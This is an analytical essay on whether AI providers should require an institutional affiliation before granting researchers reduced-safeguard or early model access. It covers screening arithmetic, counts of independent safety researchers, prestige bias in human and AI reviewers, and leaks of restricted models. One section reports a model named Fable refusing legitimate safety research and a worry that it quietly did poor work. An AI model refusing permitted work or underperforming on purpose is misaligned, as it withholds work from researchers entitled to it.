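Whether the requirement is worthwhile also depends on how many people would misuse access, which nobody knows. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a model with some of its safeguards removed. Of the 600 with an affiliation, 0.5% would misuse the model. Of the 400 who are independent, 2% would, so an independent applicant is four times as likely to misuse it. The provider can also run a check, such as verifying identity, reading past work and calling a referee. The check catches 75% of misusers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else.

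| Policy | Misusers admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 11 | 989 |
| Admit the affiliated without a check | 3 | 597 |
| Check everyone and ignore affiliation | 2.75 | about 940 |
| Check the affiliated and reject independents | 0.75 | about 567 |

Checking everyone admits slightly fewer misusers and about 343 more people with sound projects than relying on affiliation does, even though the example assumes that independents are much riskier.

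But a provider could use both filters, which would admit the fewest misusers. Compared with that policy, checking everyone lets in two more misusers and about 372 more sound projects. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a misuse does.

Let *p* be the share of a group who would misuse access, *b* the benefit of a sound project and *h* the harm of a misuse, measured in the same units. The harm should include only what access adds, because someone who could do the same damage with a freely available model gains nothing from it. Admitting the group does more good than harm if

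(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

The left side is the expected benefit from each person admitted, and the right side is the expected harm. Dividing both sides by *pb* shows that the provider should admit the group as long as *h*/*b* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. This gives a break-even point for each group:

- For affiliated applicants without a check, it is 0.995/0.005, or 199.
- For independents without a check, it is 0.98/0.02, or 49.
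- For independents who pass the check, it is about 186, because 2 misusers and 372.4 others remain.

If a misuse did 100 times as much harm as a sound project did good, the provider should reject unchecked independents and admit checked ones. The check makes independents almost as safe to admit as unchecked affiliated people.

The rule is a simple version of Kembery and Reed's recommendation that companies assess the risks and benefits of each type of access for each group of users. They count delays to safety research among the downsides of being too restrictive. In the formula, those delays are part of the *b* that a provider loses whenever it turns away a sound project.

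### What would change the answer

The example has so far left out the cost of checks. With *h* at 100 times *b*, admitting the independents who pass produces a net benefit of about 172*b*. The provider has to check all 400 to get it, so the checks are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.43*b*. A careful check could easily cost more than that when the award is a small amount of credits.

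Providers may also put a lower value on *b* than the public would. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to other people, while the provider pays for the reviewers and takes the blame for any misuse. A provider could therefore benefit from rejecting researchers whom society would want it to admit.

When misuse could do very large harm, a provider has reason to require affiliation, but only if it also checks applicants. Suppose a misuse did 500 times as much harm as a sound project did good. Independents who pass the check have a break-even point of 186, and unchecked affiliated applicants have one of 199, so neither group would be worth admitting. The provider should admit only affiliated applicants who pass the check, whose break-even point is about 756. Above that ratio, it should admit nobody. A provider that cites catastrophic risk as its reason for requiring an institution should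 therefore also check the institution's members.

Fake affiliations weaken the requirement quickly. If four of the eight dangerous independents obtained a convincing university address, the affiliated-only policy would admit seven misusers instead of three, and its break-even point would fall from 199 to about 85. If all eight did, the break-even point would fall to 54. Honest independents would still be excluded because they would not claim a false affiliation.

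Providers do face this kind of fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes "most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". Anthropic didn't report how many of the accounts relied on a false university affiliation, so this is evidence that such routes attract fraud, but not of how often a fake affiliation succeeds. Tighter verification also takes more work, so asking for an institution saves less review time.

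A better defense of the requirement is that the check may not work as well on independents. A check multiplies a group's break-even point by the share of sound applicants who pass, divided by the share of misusers who pass. In the example, the multiplier is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, which raises the break-even point from 49 to 186. If the check instead caught only half of the misusers among independents and wrongly rejected 20% of the sound applicants, the multiplier would be 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the break-even point would be only 78. If a misuse did 100 times as much harm as a sound project did good, the provider would then be right to exclude independents even after checking them.

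This could well happen, because many checks rely on records that institutions help people build. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at publications and conference attendance and, for the most dangerous tools, at grant documents or the word of a colleague at the institution who knows the project. Someone in their first year of independent work may have none of these. But an independent researcher with ten papers and a grant has most of them, while a new doctoral student may have only a supervisor. A provider worried about thin records could ask anyone with one for an interview or more references, whether or not they have an employer.

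The example also assumes that the check catches the same share of misusers in both groups, which leaves independents about four times as risky afterwards. In practice, a check might remove the source of that extra risk. Suppose six of the eight misusers among the independents had applied under false names, none of the affiliated misusers had, and an identity check stopped all six. Two misusers would remain among 394 independents, a rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.5% for the affiliated. Affiliation would then give the provider almost no further information about risk, and requiring it would exclude 392 honest people for no good reason.

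Alternatively, misusers in both groups may have genuine passports and respectable publications, and affiliated researchers may misuse access less often because a supervisor reads their logs. No check at the application stage could replace that supervisor. The provider would then have a good reason to look beyond the individual, but it should ask who will supervise the project, since many people with a university affiliation have nobody reading their logs. An affiliation requirement is useful to the extent that the two groups still differ in risk after the provider has made all other feasible checks.

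## How many researchers are affected and what they go without

The harm an affiliation requirement does depends partly on how many good researchers it turns away, and nobody has counted them. Most estimates of the AI safety workforce add up the staff of organisations, so they leave out independent researchers.

### Researchers with an organisation

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300. Its author listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many researchers each had, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there. About 80 of the 300 were in a group called "Other", whose size the author estimated by looking up everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. An earlier version counted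 some people twice, because several of the forum's leading writers worked for organisations already on the list.

The "Other" group is the closest thing to a published count of independent researchers. It also included academics and participants in training programmes, so probably well under 80 of its members were independent, but the method missed any independent who hadn't posted on that site.

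A repeat of the exercise in September 2025 found about 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) at nearly 70 active technical organisations, and about 490 more at governance, policy and advocacy organisations. The new list had no "Other" group, and only two of its technical entries were individuals, one of them a university professor.

The 2025 total could be too high or too low. The list included Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. But it listed only 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member counted about 18. It also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The true figure is more likely to be above 620 than below it.

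The list is more useful for counting very small groups. Its 38 active technical entries with five people or fewer include about 130 people in all. Around ten of these groups belong to a university, a government agency or a large company. That leaves just under 30 small organisations with about 90 people, or 15% of the total. These researchers do have an employer, but whether it counts may depend on how a reviewer reads a phrase like OpenAI's "other research organization".

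### Researchers without one

In 2024, MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46% of those alumni), 21 (29%) said they were conducting alignment research independently, and 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control. If the other alumni worked independently at the same rate, the total would be about 45. Some of these may have been doctoral students, since the answer described their work and not their employer.

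For many of them, independence may have been temporary. MATS later reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at AI companies, government institutes and established nonprofits. Another survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but no category for independents. MATS (2026) gave inconsistent figures for the share of these respondents working at AI safety organisations, with 83% or more in every cohort in the table but "50–80%+" in the summary. Both surveys probably overrepresent people whose careers went well, and neither covers applicants MATS rejected, who may be more likely to work alone.

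Grants provide another rough check. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years a well-known funder of individuals working on AI risk. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, an average of about $43,000 each. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists one researcher who received $40,000 for six months and another who received $82,298 for a year. At $80,000 a year, the fund's entire spending would have supported about 440 years of work, or fewer than 50 people at a time.

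The real number was lower, because the fund also paid for other things. It gave one student $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, so not every individual recipient was independent. Two of the larger grants went to a nonprofit that builds websites and a maker of YouTube videos. The public lists are also incomplete. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million, and 52 of the recipients had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

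The Long-Term Future Fund was only one of several funders. *Closing the LTFF* explained that others had since set up large programmes for technical research and career changes. It also listed grants to individuals among those that were legally complex and took a disproportionate amount of time, so funders, like model providers, find organisations easier to deal with.

No sound count of independent technical researchers exists, but 50 to 250 is a reasonable guess. The low end is slightly more than the 45 or so from MATS's early programmes alone. The high end is slightly more than the roughly 225 there would be if all 80 people in the 2022 "Other" group were independent and their number grew as fast as organisations' staff, which rose from about 220 to 620. On that range, independents would make up 7% to 29% of the technical field.

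The number could be higher if many new fellows work without an institution after they finish. Fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If one in ten of them spent six months without an institution, that would add 100 to 125 people at any given time. The range also leaves out people who do safety research in their spare time. One MATS alumnus was a postdoc in another subject who thought about alignment outside work. This person would pass an email check, although the university had nothing to do with the safety research.

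### What researchers gave up in 2023

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers in 2023 about how access to models affected their work. Six worked at universities, four worked at private AI firms, and two were academics on sabbatical at firms. None was independent, so the interviews are evidence of what researchers lacked even when they had an institution.

Seven of the eight academics said that access helped to decide which projects they took on. One recalled "entire projects that we might have done" with better access. The obstacles depended on the research:

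- **Training.** One researcher wanted to compare two ways of training a model further, on example answers and on human ratings. OpenAI's public interface offered only training on examples, so the comparison was impossible there.
- **Information about the model.** Eight interviewees said that providers disclosed too little about how they had trained their models. Someone who found a worrying behaviour couldn't tell whether the model had learned it directly from its training data or had developed it by generalising from something else.
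- **Size.** Seven raised the problem of abilities that appear only in the largest models. One wanted to find out how models remember what *x* and *y* stand for. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the open models whose workings the researcher could inspect struggled with it.
- **Money.** A doctoral student said that running enough queries for statistically significant results was expensive without free credits.

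An affiliation requirement caused none of these problems, since the interviewees already had the affiliations that such a rule requires. Independent researchers would have faced the same obstacles with less money and fewer colleagues who might know someone at a provider.

Of the 66 safety papers in Bucknall and Trager's review of published research, 37 came from private firms, 18 from academics, 10 from collaborations between the two, and only one from independent researchers, who had built the model they studied. The sample favours established groups because it started with papers from five AI companies and research organisations and added papers that cited them. It also left out most informal work, though posts on the forum LessWrong were the most common type of publication in the MATS survey. Finding only one paper by independents is therefore weak evidence of how much research they were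 doing.

### The model access gap

By 2026, outsiders were worried about access to AI models for use in their work as well as for study. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a company's own staff can use and what is available to outside safety researchers, auditors and others with similar aims. As models take over more research work, people with weaker models fall behind even if their projects don't involve studying model internals.

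In *Model access for third parties*, Nardo argued that outsiders could soon spend billions of dollars on AI labour, but that publicly available models might lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. How much a fixed delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the speed-up that AI gives to research grows exponentially, a three-month-old model is always worse by the same factor, but if growth is faster than exponential, the factor increases. In an example Nardo took from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, the best AI in February 2029 would speed up software research 84 times, and one three months older would speed it up 9 times. By May 2029, the figures would be 1,700 and 84, so the disadvantage from the same delay would grow from about 9-fold to 20-fold.

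These numbers are speculative, and Nardo expected them to overstate the gap because much of outsiders' work would benefit less from AI than software research would. But the argument doesn't depend on a 1,700-fold speed-up, since even a model that doubled a researcher's productivity would be a serious advantage if only company staff had it.

Nardo listed five causes of the gap, from most to least serious. The last column of the table shows how much difference an institution makes to each.

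| Cause | Nardo's view in July 2026 | Does an institution help? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies never release their best models | The biggest concern | Only if it is on a partner list, which few research groups are |
| Companies release models late | Delays will probably grow as governments get involved | Mainly for established evaluators, who may get a short early test |
| Safeguards block useful work | Probably not a major cause, but could become one | Sometimes, if it can negotiate an exemption |
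| Models cost too much or have usage limits | Philanthropists can probably cover the cost | Yes, for some free credits |
| Outsiders can't train or adapt models for their own tasks | Unlikely to matter much | It did not for the academics interviewed in 2023 |

Almost none of the groups on Nardo's list of outsiders had access to the strongest internal models in late June 2026. The list included METR, Apollo Research, university laboratories and grantmakers, so belonging to a respected organisation was not enough to get access. One person argued in reply that this could eventually affect people inside the companies too, because most safety staff at frontier companies will not work for the leading company, and even the leader may restrict its best model to a small group of employees.

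Nardo had not seen outside researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several people replied with examples. These included the blocked documents at Forethought and the trouble with cybersecurity filters. Someone familiar with METR's work also wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another person couldn't get Fable to discuss an article's point about whether the human brain is undertrained.

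A researcher working on small models with unusual designs quickly gave up on Fable after it refused a request and then a shorter version of it. The researcher also worried that Fable might quietly do poor work on requests it accepted. Others did similar work without difficulty. The researchers could only guess at the cause of the refusals, which may have been something earlier in the conversation or a biology filter reacting to talk of brain-like networks.

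These accounts show that safeguards did interfere with legitimate safety research, contrary to Nardo's impression. They can't show how often, because people whose requests were refused are more likely to reply to a post about refusals, and some commenters had used Fable for only a few days. Those affected included staff of recognised organisations. One commenter pointed out that outside organisations could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but knew of no equivalent for AI research. If there was none, institutional affiliation would not have solved the problem.

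It's hard to measure how much more access organisations have than independent researchers, because some organisations don't disclose theirs. METR generally discloses its access to a model when it publishes an evaluation of that model. Commenters suggested that organisations might not announce special access because doing so could attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the AI company for the same access. Another commenter found the second reason unconvincing, since a company can easily ignore such requests, and objected to evaluators keeping quiet about restrictions on a model that was already public.

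### Open-weight models as a substitute

A researcher who can't get special access to a closed model can often study an open-weight one. In April 2026, Tanya Verma observed that about two-thirds of the posters at a MATS symposium used a Chinese open-weight model. So these models were good enough for a large share of projects in a competitive safety programme, which weakens the claim that researchers without special access can do little.

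The tally doesn't show why the researchers chose those models. Some may have wanted a closed model but couldn't get access to one. Others may have needed to inspect or change a model's internals, which ordinary customers of closed models can't do. Affiliation rules are unlikely to be the main reason, since MATS fellows have the backing of a recognised programme. The tally also covers only posters from one programme, so it doesn't show what independent researchers elsewhere use or which projects they never started.

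Academics already relied on open models before Chinese ones became popular. In Bucknall and Trager's review, 10 of the 18 academic papers used only open models, while five used only a provider's interface. The most capable open models were then well behind GPT-4, so several interviewees found them inadequate. Better open models have since reduced that problem. Some researchers still need the latest capabilities, but someone studying how lying shows up in a model's internal activity may not.

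Independent researchers have produced important work without access to a frontier company's models. Zhang and colleagues describe research on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Independents supported by the Long-Term Future Fund worked on it at around the same time as Anthropic, and Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of them. Zhang considered the two groups' research among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft disagreed, and thought that only Anthropic's work had enough evidence behind it to be worth building on. Even if that is right, the independents had found a promising question without such access. It is unclear whether better access would have strengthened their evidence, because Anthropic's team also had more money and staff.

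Open models don't help with questions about a particular closed product, such as whether its safeguards work. A researcher can remove an open model's refusal training and study how the model then behaves. But the result may not apply to a closed model with different abilities, so a provider deciding whether to release its own model would have good reason to ask for a direct test.

Open models also cost money to run. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that training the largest ones was too expensive and complicated to be practical. But smaller experiments can be cheap. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a study of whether models that learn to follow easy instructions also follow hard ones. The study produced a paper and a public benchmark.

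### What affiliation rules add

Many of the losses described here would remain even if providers abolished every affiliation requirement. One way to isolate the effect of these requirements is to imagine an independent researcher getting a university post but keeping the same skills, project and contacts.

The new post would make the researcher eligible for OpenAI's credits, worth up to $1,000 a year. If there are 50 to 250 independents and each would otherwise have received the full amount, the rule costs them $50,000 to $250,000 a year in total. One modest grant could replace all the credits they go without. Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme open to individuals, expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

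Lack of money is often a bigger obstacle than the eligibility rules. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, more than the $5,000 monthly stipend. Six months of computing at that rate would cost $48,000, more than the entire $40,000 six-month grant that Zhang and colleagues describe. An extra $1,000 in credits would cover less than four days of computing at that rate. For the most expensive projects, an independent researcher may be better off looking for a larger grant than for an affiliation.

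The university post would also do little to get the researcher an unreleased model. Most universities aren't on the partner lists either, and Apollo Research had to use Fable with its filters on AI research. A job at METR would help much more, but METR has run evaluations for years and already has agreements with the companies. Part of what independents lack at this level is therefore a track record and a working relationship with the companies, which a new employee of an unknown nonprofit would lack too.

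Affiliation requirements matter most for projects that need reduced safeguards or restricted data, because a personal grant can't buy either. There is no public record of how many independent researchers have applied for such access or how many had good projects. If one in ten independent researchers needed it, that would be 5 to 25 people at a time.

Independents have had this kind of access before. A participant in the discussion under *Model access for third parties* recalled that unaffiliated researchers were among the outsiders who could use the raw version of GPT-4 around 2023. The raw version was less useful than the finished model, and most outsiders weren't interested. The participant added that non-public models had since become harder to obtain and might now need government approval. A company that wanted to restore access for individuals might have to read thousands of applications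 to find the few strong projects.

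## What experiments show about judging people by their institution

No known experiment has tested whether people with an institution behave better than independents once they have access to an AI model. The nearest controlled evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers for a journal or conference. An experimenter can show the author's name and institution to some reviewers, hide them from others, and compare their verdicts on the same work. A provider's staff make a similar judgment when they read a proposal that names a university.

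### Human reviewers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran a trial at a computer science conference, which they describe in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to reviewers from both groups, usually two from each. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, so that they could check whether the other group favoured some authors more than quality would justify.

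For papers of equal estimated quality, the odds of a positive review were 1.58 times as high if an author came from a top-50 university, 1.63 times as high for a famous author, and 2.10 times as high for an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper otherwise had a 30% chance of a positive review, an author from a top-50 university would raise it to about 40%, and an author at one of those four companies would raise it to about 47%.

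These figures are less reliable than they look because the estimate of quality was noisy. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that if top universities do submit better papers, a noisy score captures only part of their advantage, and the statistical test can count the rest as bias. Under plausible conditions, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time could give one at least half the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the bias was absent.

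*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single manuscript, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
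|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

This effect is very large, but it reflects personal fame rather than affiliation, since both men worked at Chapman University. It also comes from one paper. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were more lenient than those who found his name on the manuscript later, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version.

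Tomkins and colleagues recount a 1982 study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented author names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the papers had already been published, which left nine papers for full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

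The journals in Peters and Ceci's study rejected about 80% of submissions, so nine average papers would get one acceptance or none about 44% of the time. The study's nine papers got one, but they had already been accepted once, so they should have done better than average. When a machine learning conference later sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again. Even at 38%, nine papers would get one acceptance or none only about 9% of the time. That hints at a real penalty, although the two fields and periods are very different. Peters and Ceci also had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under invented authors at famous universities, so their result could reflect erratic reviewing as well as bias.

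*Judging the Paper by Its Cover* (2025) is the cleanest test of affiliation itself. In this experiment at a workshop for early-career economists, all the papers were anonymous, and the only difference was whether reviewers could see the author's institution. When they could, they substantially favoured papers from prestigious institutions. This bias came mainly from reviewers at similarly ranked institutions.

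### AI reviewers

A provider with thousands of applications might have an AI model read them first. AI models favour prestigious institutions too, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers from a machine learning conference and changed only the author's university. All nine favoured highly ranked universities over lower-ranked ones, and one model's review included the remark "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Most ratings did not change, however. On papers the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini rated the paper higher under the higher-ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and lower in 6.2%, and the rest were ties.

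In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini, which judged the same papers attributed to authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. The lesser-known affiliations lowered quality scores by 1% or less and raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. The test used only ten papers, all already published in a leading journal, so the effect on borderline work could be larger.

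In *When AI reviews science* (2026), labeling a paper as coming from a prestigious source raised scores by an average of 0.25 points, while a low-prestige label lowered them by 0.72.

Independent researchers have no institution to name, and the closest test of their position is more encouraging. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models rate 330 papers, mostly from economics journals, under different names and institutions. All four rated papers higher when the author was supposedly at MIT or Harvard. Papers under randomly generated names with no affiliation scored about the same as anonymous ones. One model, Gemma, rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa below anonymous papers, so naming a less prestigious institution could be worse than naming none. But a missing affiliation may look like an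 omission, and a model might react differently to an applicant who states that they have no employer.

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 600 papers. Four of them scored a paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was a famous senior researcher than when the author was less established. The experiment did not vary the institution, but it shows that newer models still respond to status.

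Models may behave differently when they allocate a resource instead of judging quality. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one person. Most models favoured doctoral candidates over tenured professors, and the three large models tended to favour people from poorer countries. So a model that screens applications for free credits might favour need over prestige. In a pilot that didn't limit the professor to one recipient, every model approved every request. A model that did the same with access applications would be a poor security check.

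### When prestige is useful evidence

Reviewers may have good reason to consider an institution's prestige. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* relays an argument by Marsh and colleagues that prestigious institutions may do well because they have stronger researchers. A reviewer with little time can't assess everything in a paper, and knowing the institution may help them judge the rest.

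A standard formula shows how much weight it deserves. If *s* is a reviewer's unbiased score for a paper and *m* is the average quality of papers from similar institutions, the best estimate of the paper's quality is roughly

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*,

where *r* is the reliability of the score, measured by how well two reviewers of the same paper agree. With the correlation of 0.38 from the 2017 trial, a single reviewer should give the group average 62% of the weight. Suppose papers from top universities really are half a point better on average. Two papers with the same score from one reviewer would then deserve estimates 0.31 points apart. A hurried reading has a lower *r*, so it justifies an even larger gap.

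With four reviewers, the reliability of their average score rises to about 0.71 and the justified gap falls to about 0.14 points. But if each reviewer adds 0.31 points for a top university, the average still includes the full 0.31. Reviewers who each use prestige sensibly can therefore together give it more than twice the weight it deserves. It would be better to hide the institution from reviewers and take it into account once, at the end.

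There is good evidence that prestige predicts quality. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) cites research showing that an institution's rank predicts its researchers' productivity beyond individual factors. Zhao and colleagues also analysed human reviews of more than 18,000 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. They compared papers that had appeared online before review, whose authors a reviewer could look up, with papers that had not. Ratings rose with each step on a ten-step scale of institutional rank, by 0.071 points when reviewers could find the authors and by 0.050 when they probably couldn't. About 70% of the advantage therefore remained without visible names. Visibility added at most 0.19 points to the gap between the top and bottom ranks, and it mattered mostly for borderline papers. Authors who post their work early may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than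 a randomised one.

Other findings are hard to explain as sensible use of evidence. In the Nobel experiment, reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the figures and tables as more appropriate, which they could judge for themselves. At the economics workshop, the bias came mainly from reviewers at similarly ranked institutions, although an institution's rank should be about equally informative to everyone. When Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model invent CVs, those for people at prestigious universities listed tenure far more often, whereas in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. A reviewer who reasons soundly from false beliefs about institutions will still misjudge people.

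Experiments with identical papers show that reviewers give weight to affiliation, but testing whether they give it too much requires comparing their judgments with later outcomes. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carries no information in their experiment because the papers are identical. That is true for the experimenter, who assigned the universities at random, but a reviewer does not know the assignment was random.

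### From papers to access decisions

Access reviewers usually have to judge whether a project is worth supporting and whether the applicant can be trusted, and the peer review experiments are relevant to the first judgment. If a provider's staff can see affiliations, they will probably overrate some projects from famous universities and underrate some from elsewhere, especially near the cut-off. An affiliation requirement goes much further, since it rules out even an excellent project if the applicant has no institution.

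The experiments provide almost no evidence about the second judgment. A university that produces better papers doesn't necessarily employ people who are more honest or more careful with their passwords. The experiments also don't test the argument that an institution answers for its members' misuse, because peer review has no equivalent arrangement. Finding out whether affiliated people have leaked or misused what they were given would require incident records.

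Most of these studies also don't compare people who have an institution with people who don't. Tomkins and colleagues compared papers by mostly academic authors with the rest and found no significant difference. The odds ratio was 1.07, but the plausible range ran from about 0.7 to 1.7, and the other group mixed unaffiliated authors with staff of companies, governments and nonprofits. They also report that in an earlier trial by Rebecca Blank, covering 1,498 economics papers, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Many economists outside academia work for central banks and research institutes, so this may not apply to independent researchers.

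Lacking a track record may be a bigger handicap than lacking an employer. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names. The models in *Justice in Judgment* also favoured authors with 100 top publications over authors with none. A provider that replaced its affiliation requirement with a review of past publications could still favour established people, even on projects where their record is irrelevant.

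AlDahoul and colleagues describe a field experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which researchers received emails asking for papers and data. The requester's institution mattered more for requests for datasets than for articles. Deciding whether to share data is closer to deciding whether to grant model access, but the experiment tested who received the data, not what they did with it.

### A direct test

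A provider could test affiliation directly by opening an existing access programme to independents for one or two rounds:

1. One team checks identities and removes names, institutions and email domains from the applications.
2. Two randomly assigned reviewers score each project and its security plan, one with the affiliation hidden and one with it visible. Carreras et al. (2023), in *Don't judge a paper by its cover*, registered a similar design for a conference.
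3. Using only the blind scores, the provider admits the clearly strong applications and rejects the clearly weak ones. A lottery decides the borderline cases, with the same odds for everyone.
4. The provider monitors everyone it admits in the same way for a year. It records breaches such as shared accounts, work outside the approved project and missed security updates.
5. Graders who don't know the affiliations assess both the breaches and the research.

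The main result would be the difference in breaches between affiliated and independent researchers with similar blind scores. The provider could also check which set of scores better predicted conduct and output. If it was the scores from reviewers who saw affiliations, prestige would be useful evidence. Comparing lottery winners with losers would show how much access improved people's research. The lottery also stops staff from breaking ties in favour of familiar institutions. If they did, the only independents in the comparison would be unusually impressive ones.

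Hiding affiliations takes some care. GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers after the names had been removed, so an application that lists past work could easily reveal the applicant's identity. The provider should also tell applicants about the lottery. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out lying to participants, and OpenAI has already used a lottery to allocate free academic accounts.

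The test could show whether affiliation predicts conduct, but not whether it causes good conduct, because the provider can't assign people to universities. The provider could, however, offer a randomly chosen half of the admitted independents a host organisation with a supervisor. If those offered a host committed fewer breaches than the other half, that would support the accountability argument. If not, any advantage of affiliated researchers would more likely come from who they are.

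The main difficulty is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between breach rates of 10% and 20%, the provider would need about 200 people in each group, which a credit programme with thousands of applications could manage. To have the same chance with serious misuse, at the rates of 0.5% and 2% invented for the earlier screening example, it would need about 860 in each group, probably more than all the independent safety researchers there are. Trials of reduced-safeguard access would be smaller still, so finding no misuse would prove little. If 100 independent researchers used such a model for a year without misusing it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 3%.

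## What leaks and incidents show about affiliated recipients

Incident reports are the most direct public evidence of what people do with access. Since 2023, several models and accounts have leaked or caused damage after a provider entrusted them to people with good institutional standing. These cases show that affiliation doesn't guarantee safe conduct, but their causes differ, and an affiliation requirement could plausibly prevent only some of them.

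### Deliberate leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to outside researchers. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes the terms, under which Meta would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations. Recipients agreed to a noncommercial licence and received the model's weights. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a download link on 4chan on 3 March. Meta filed takedown requests, but copies spread quickly. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that one programmer got a version running on a laptop.

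It isn't clear that a genuine researcher leaked Meta's model. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained a code for tracing leakers, which suggests that the copy came through Meta's application process. But the applicant could have invented an affiliation, or someone could have stolen the copy from an honest recipient. Two US senators wrote that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", in a letter that the Office of Senator Josh Hawley published in June 2023 in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*. If so, Meta did little to check the affiliations it asked for.

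In a clearer case, a model that the French company Mistral had given to a few selected customers leaked online in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers. The employee's affiliation with a company Mistral had chosen did not prevent the leak.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. People in a private Discord chat were using the model that same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that one member's job with an Anthropic contractor helped the group find the model. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its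 core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". As an invented example, if 2,000 employees each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If a provider instead admits 40 independent researchers who are each 20 times as likely to leak it, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The companies might do much more good with the model, but a provider that counts the organisations on its list can badly underestimate how many people it is trusting.

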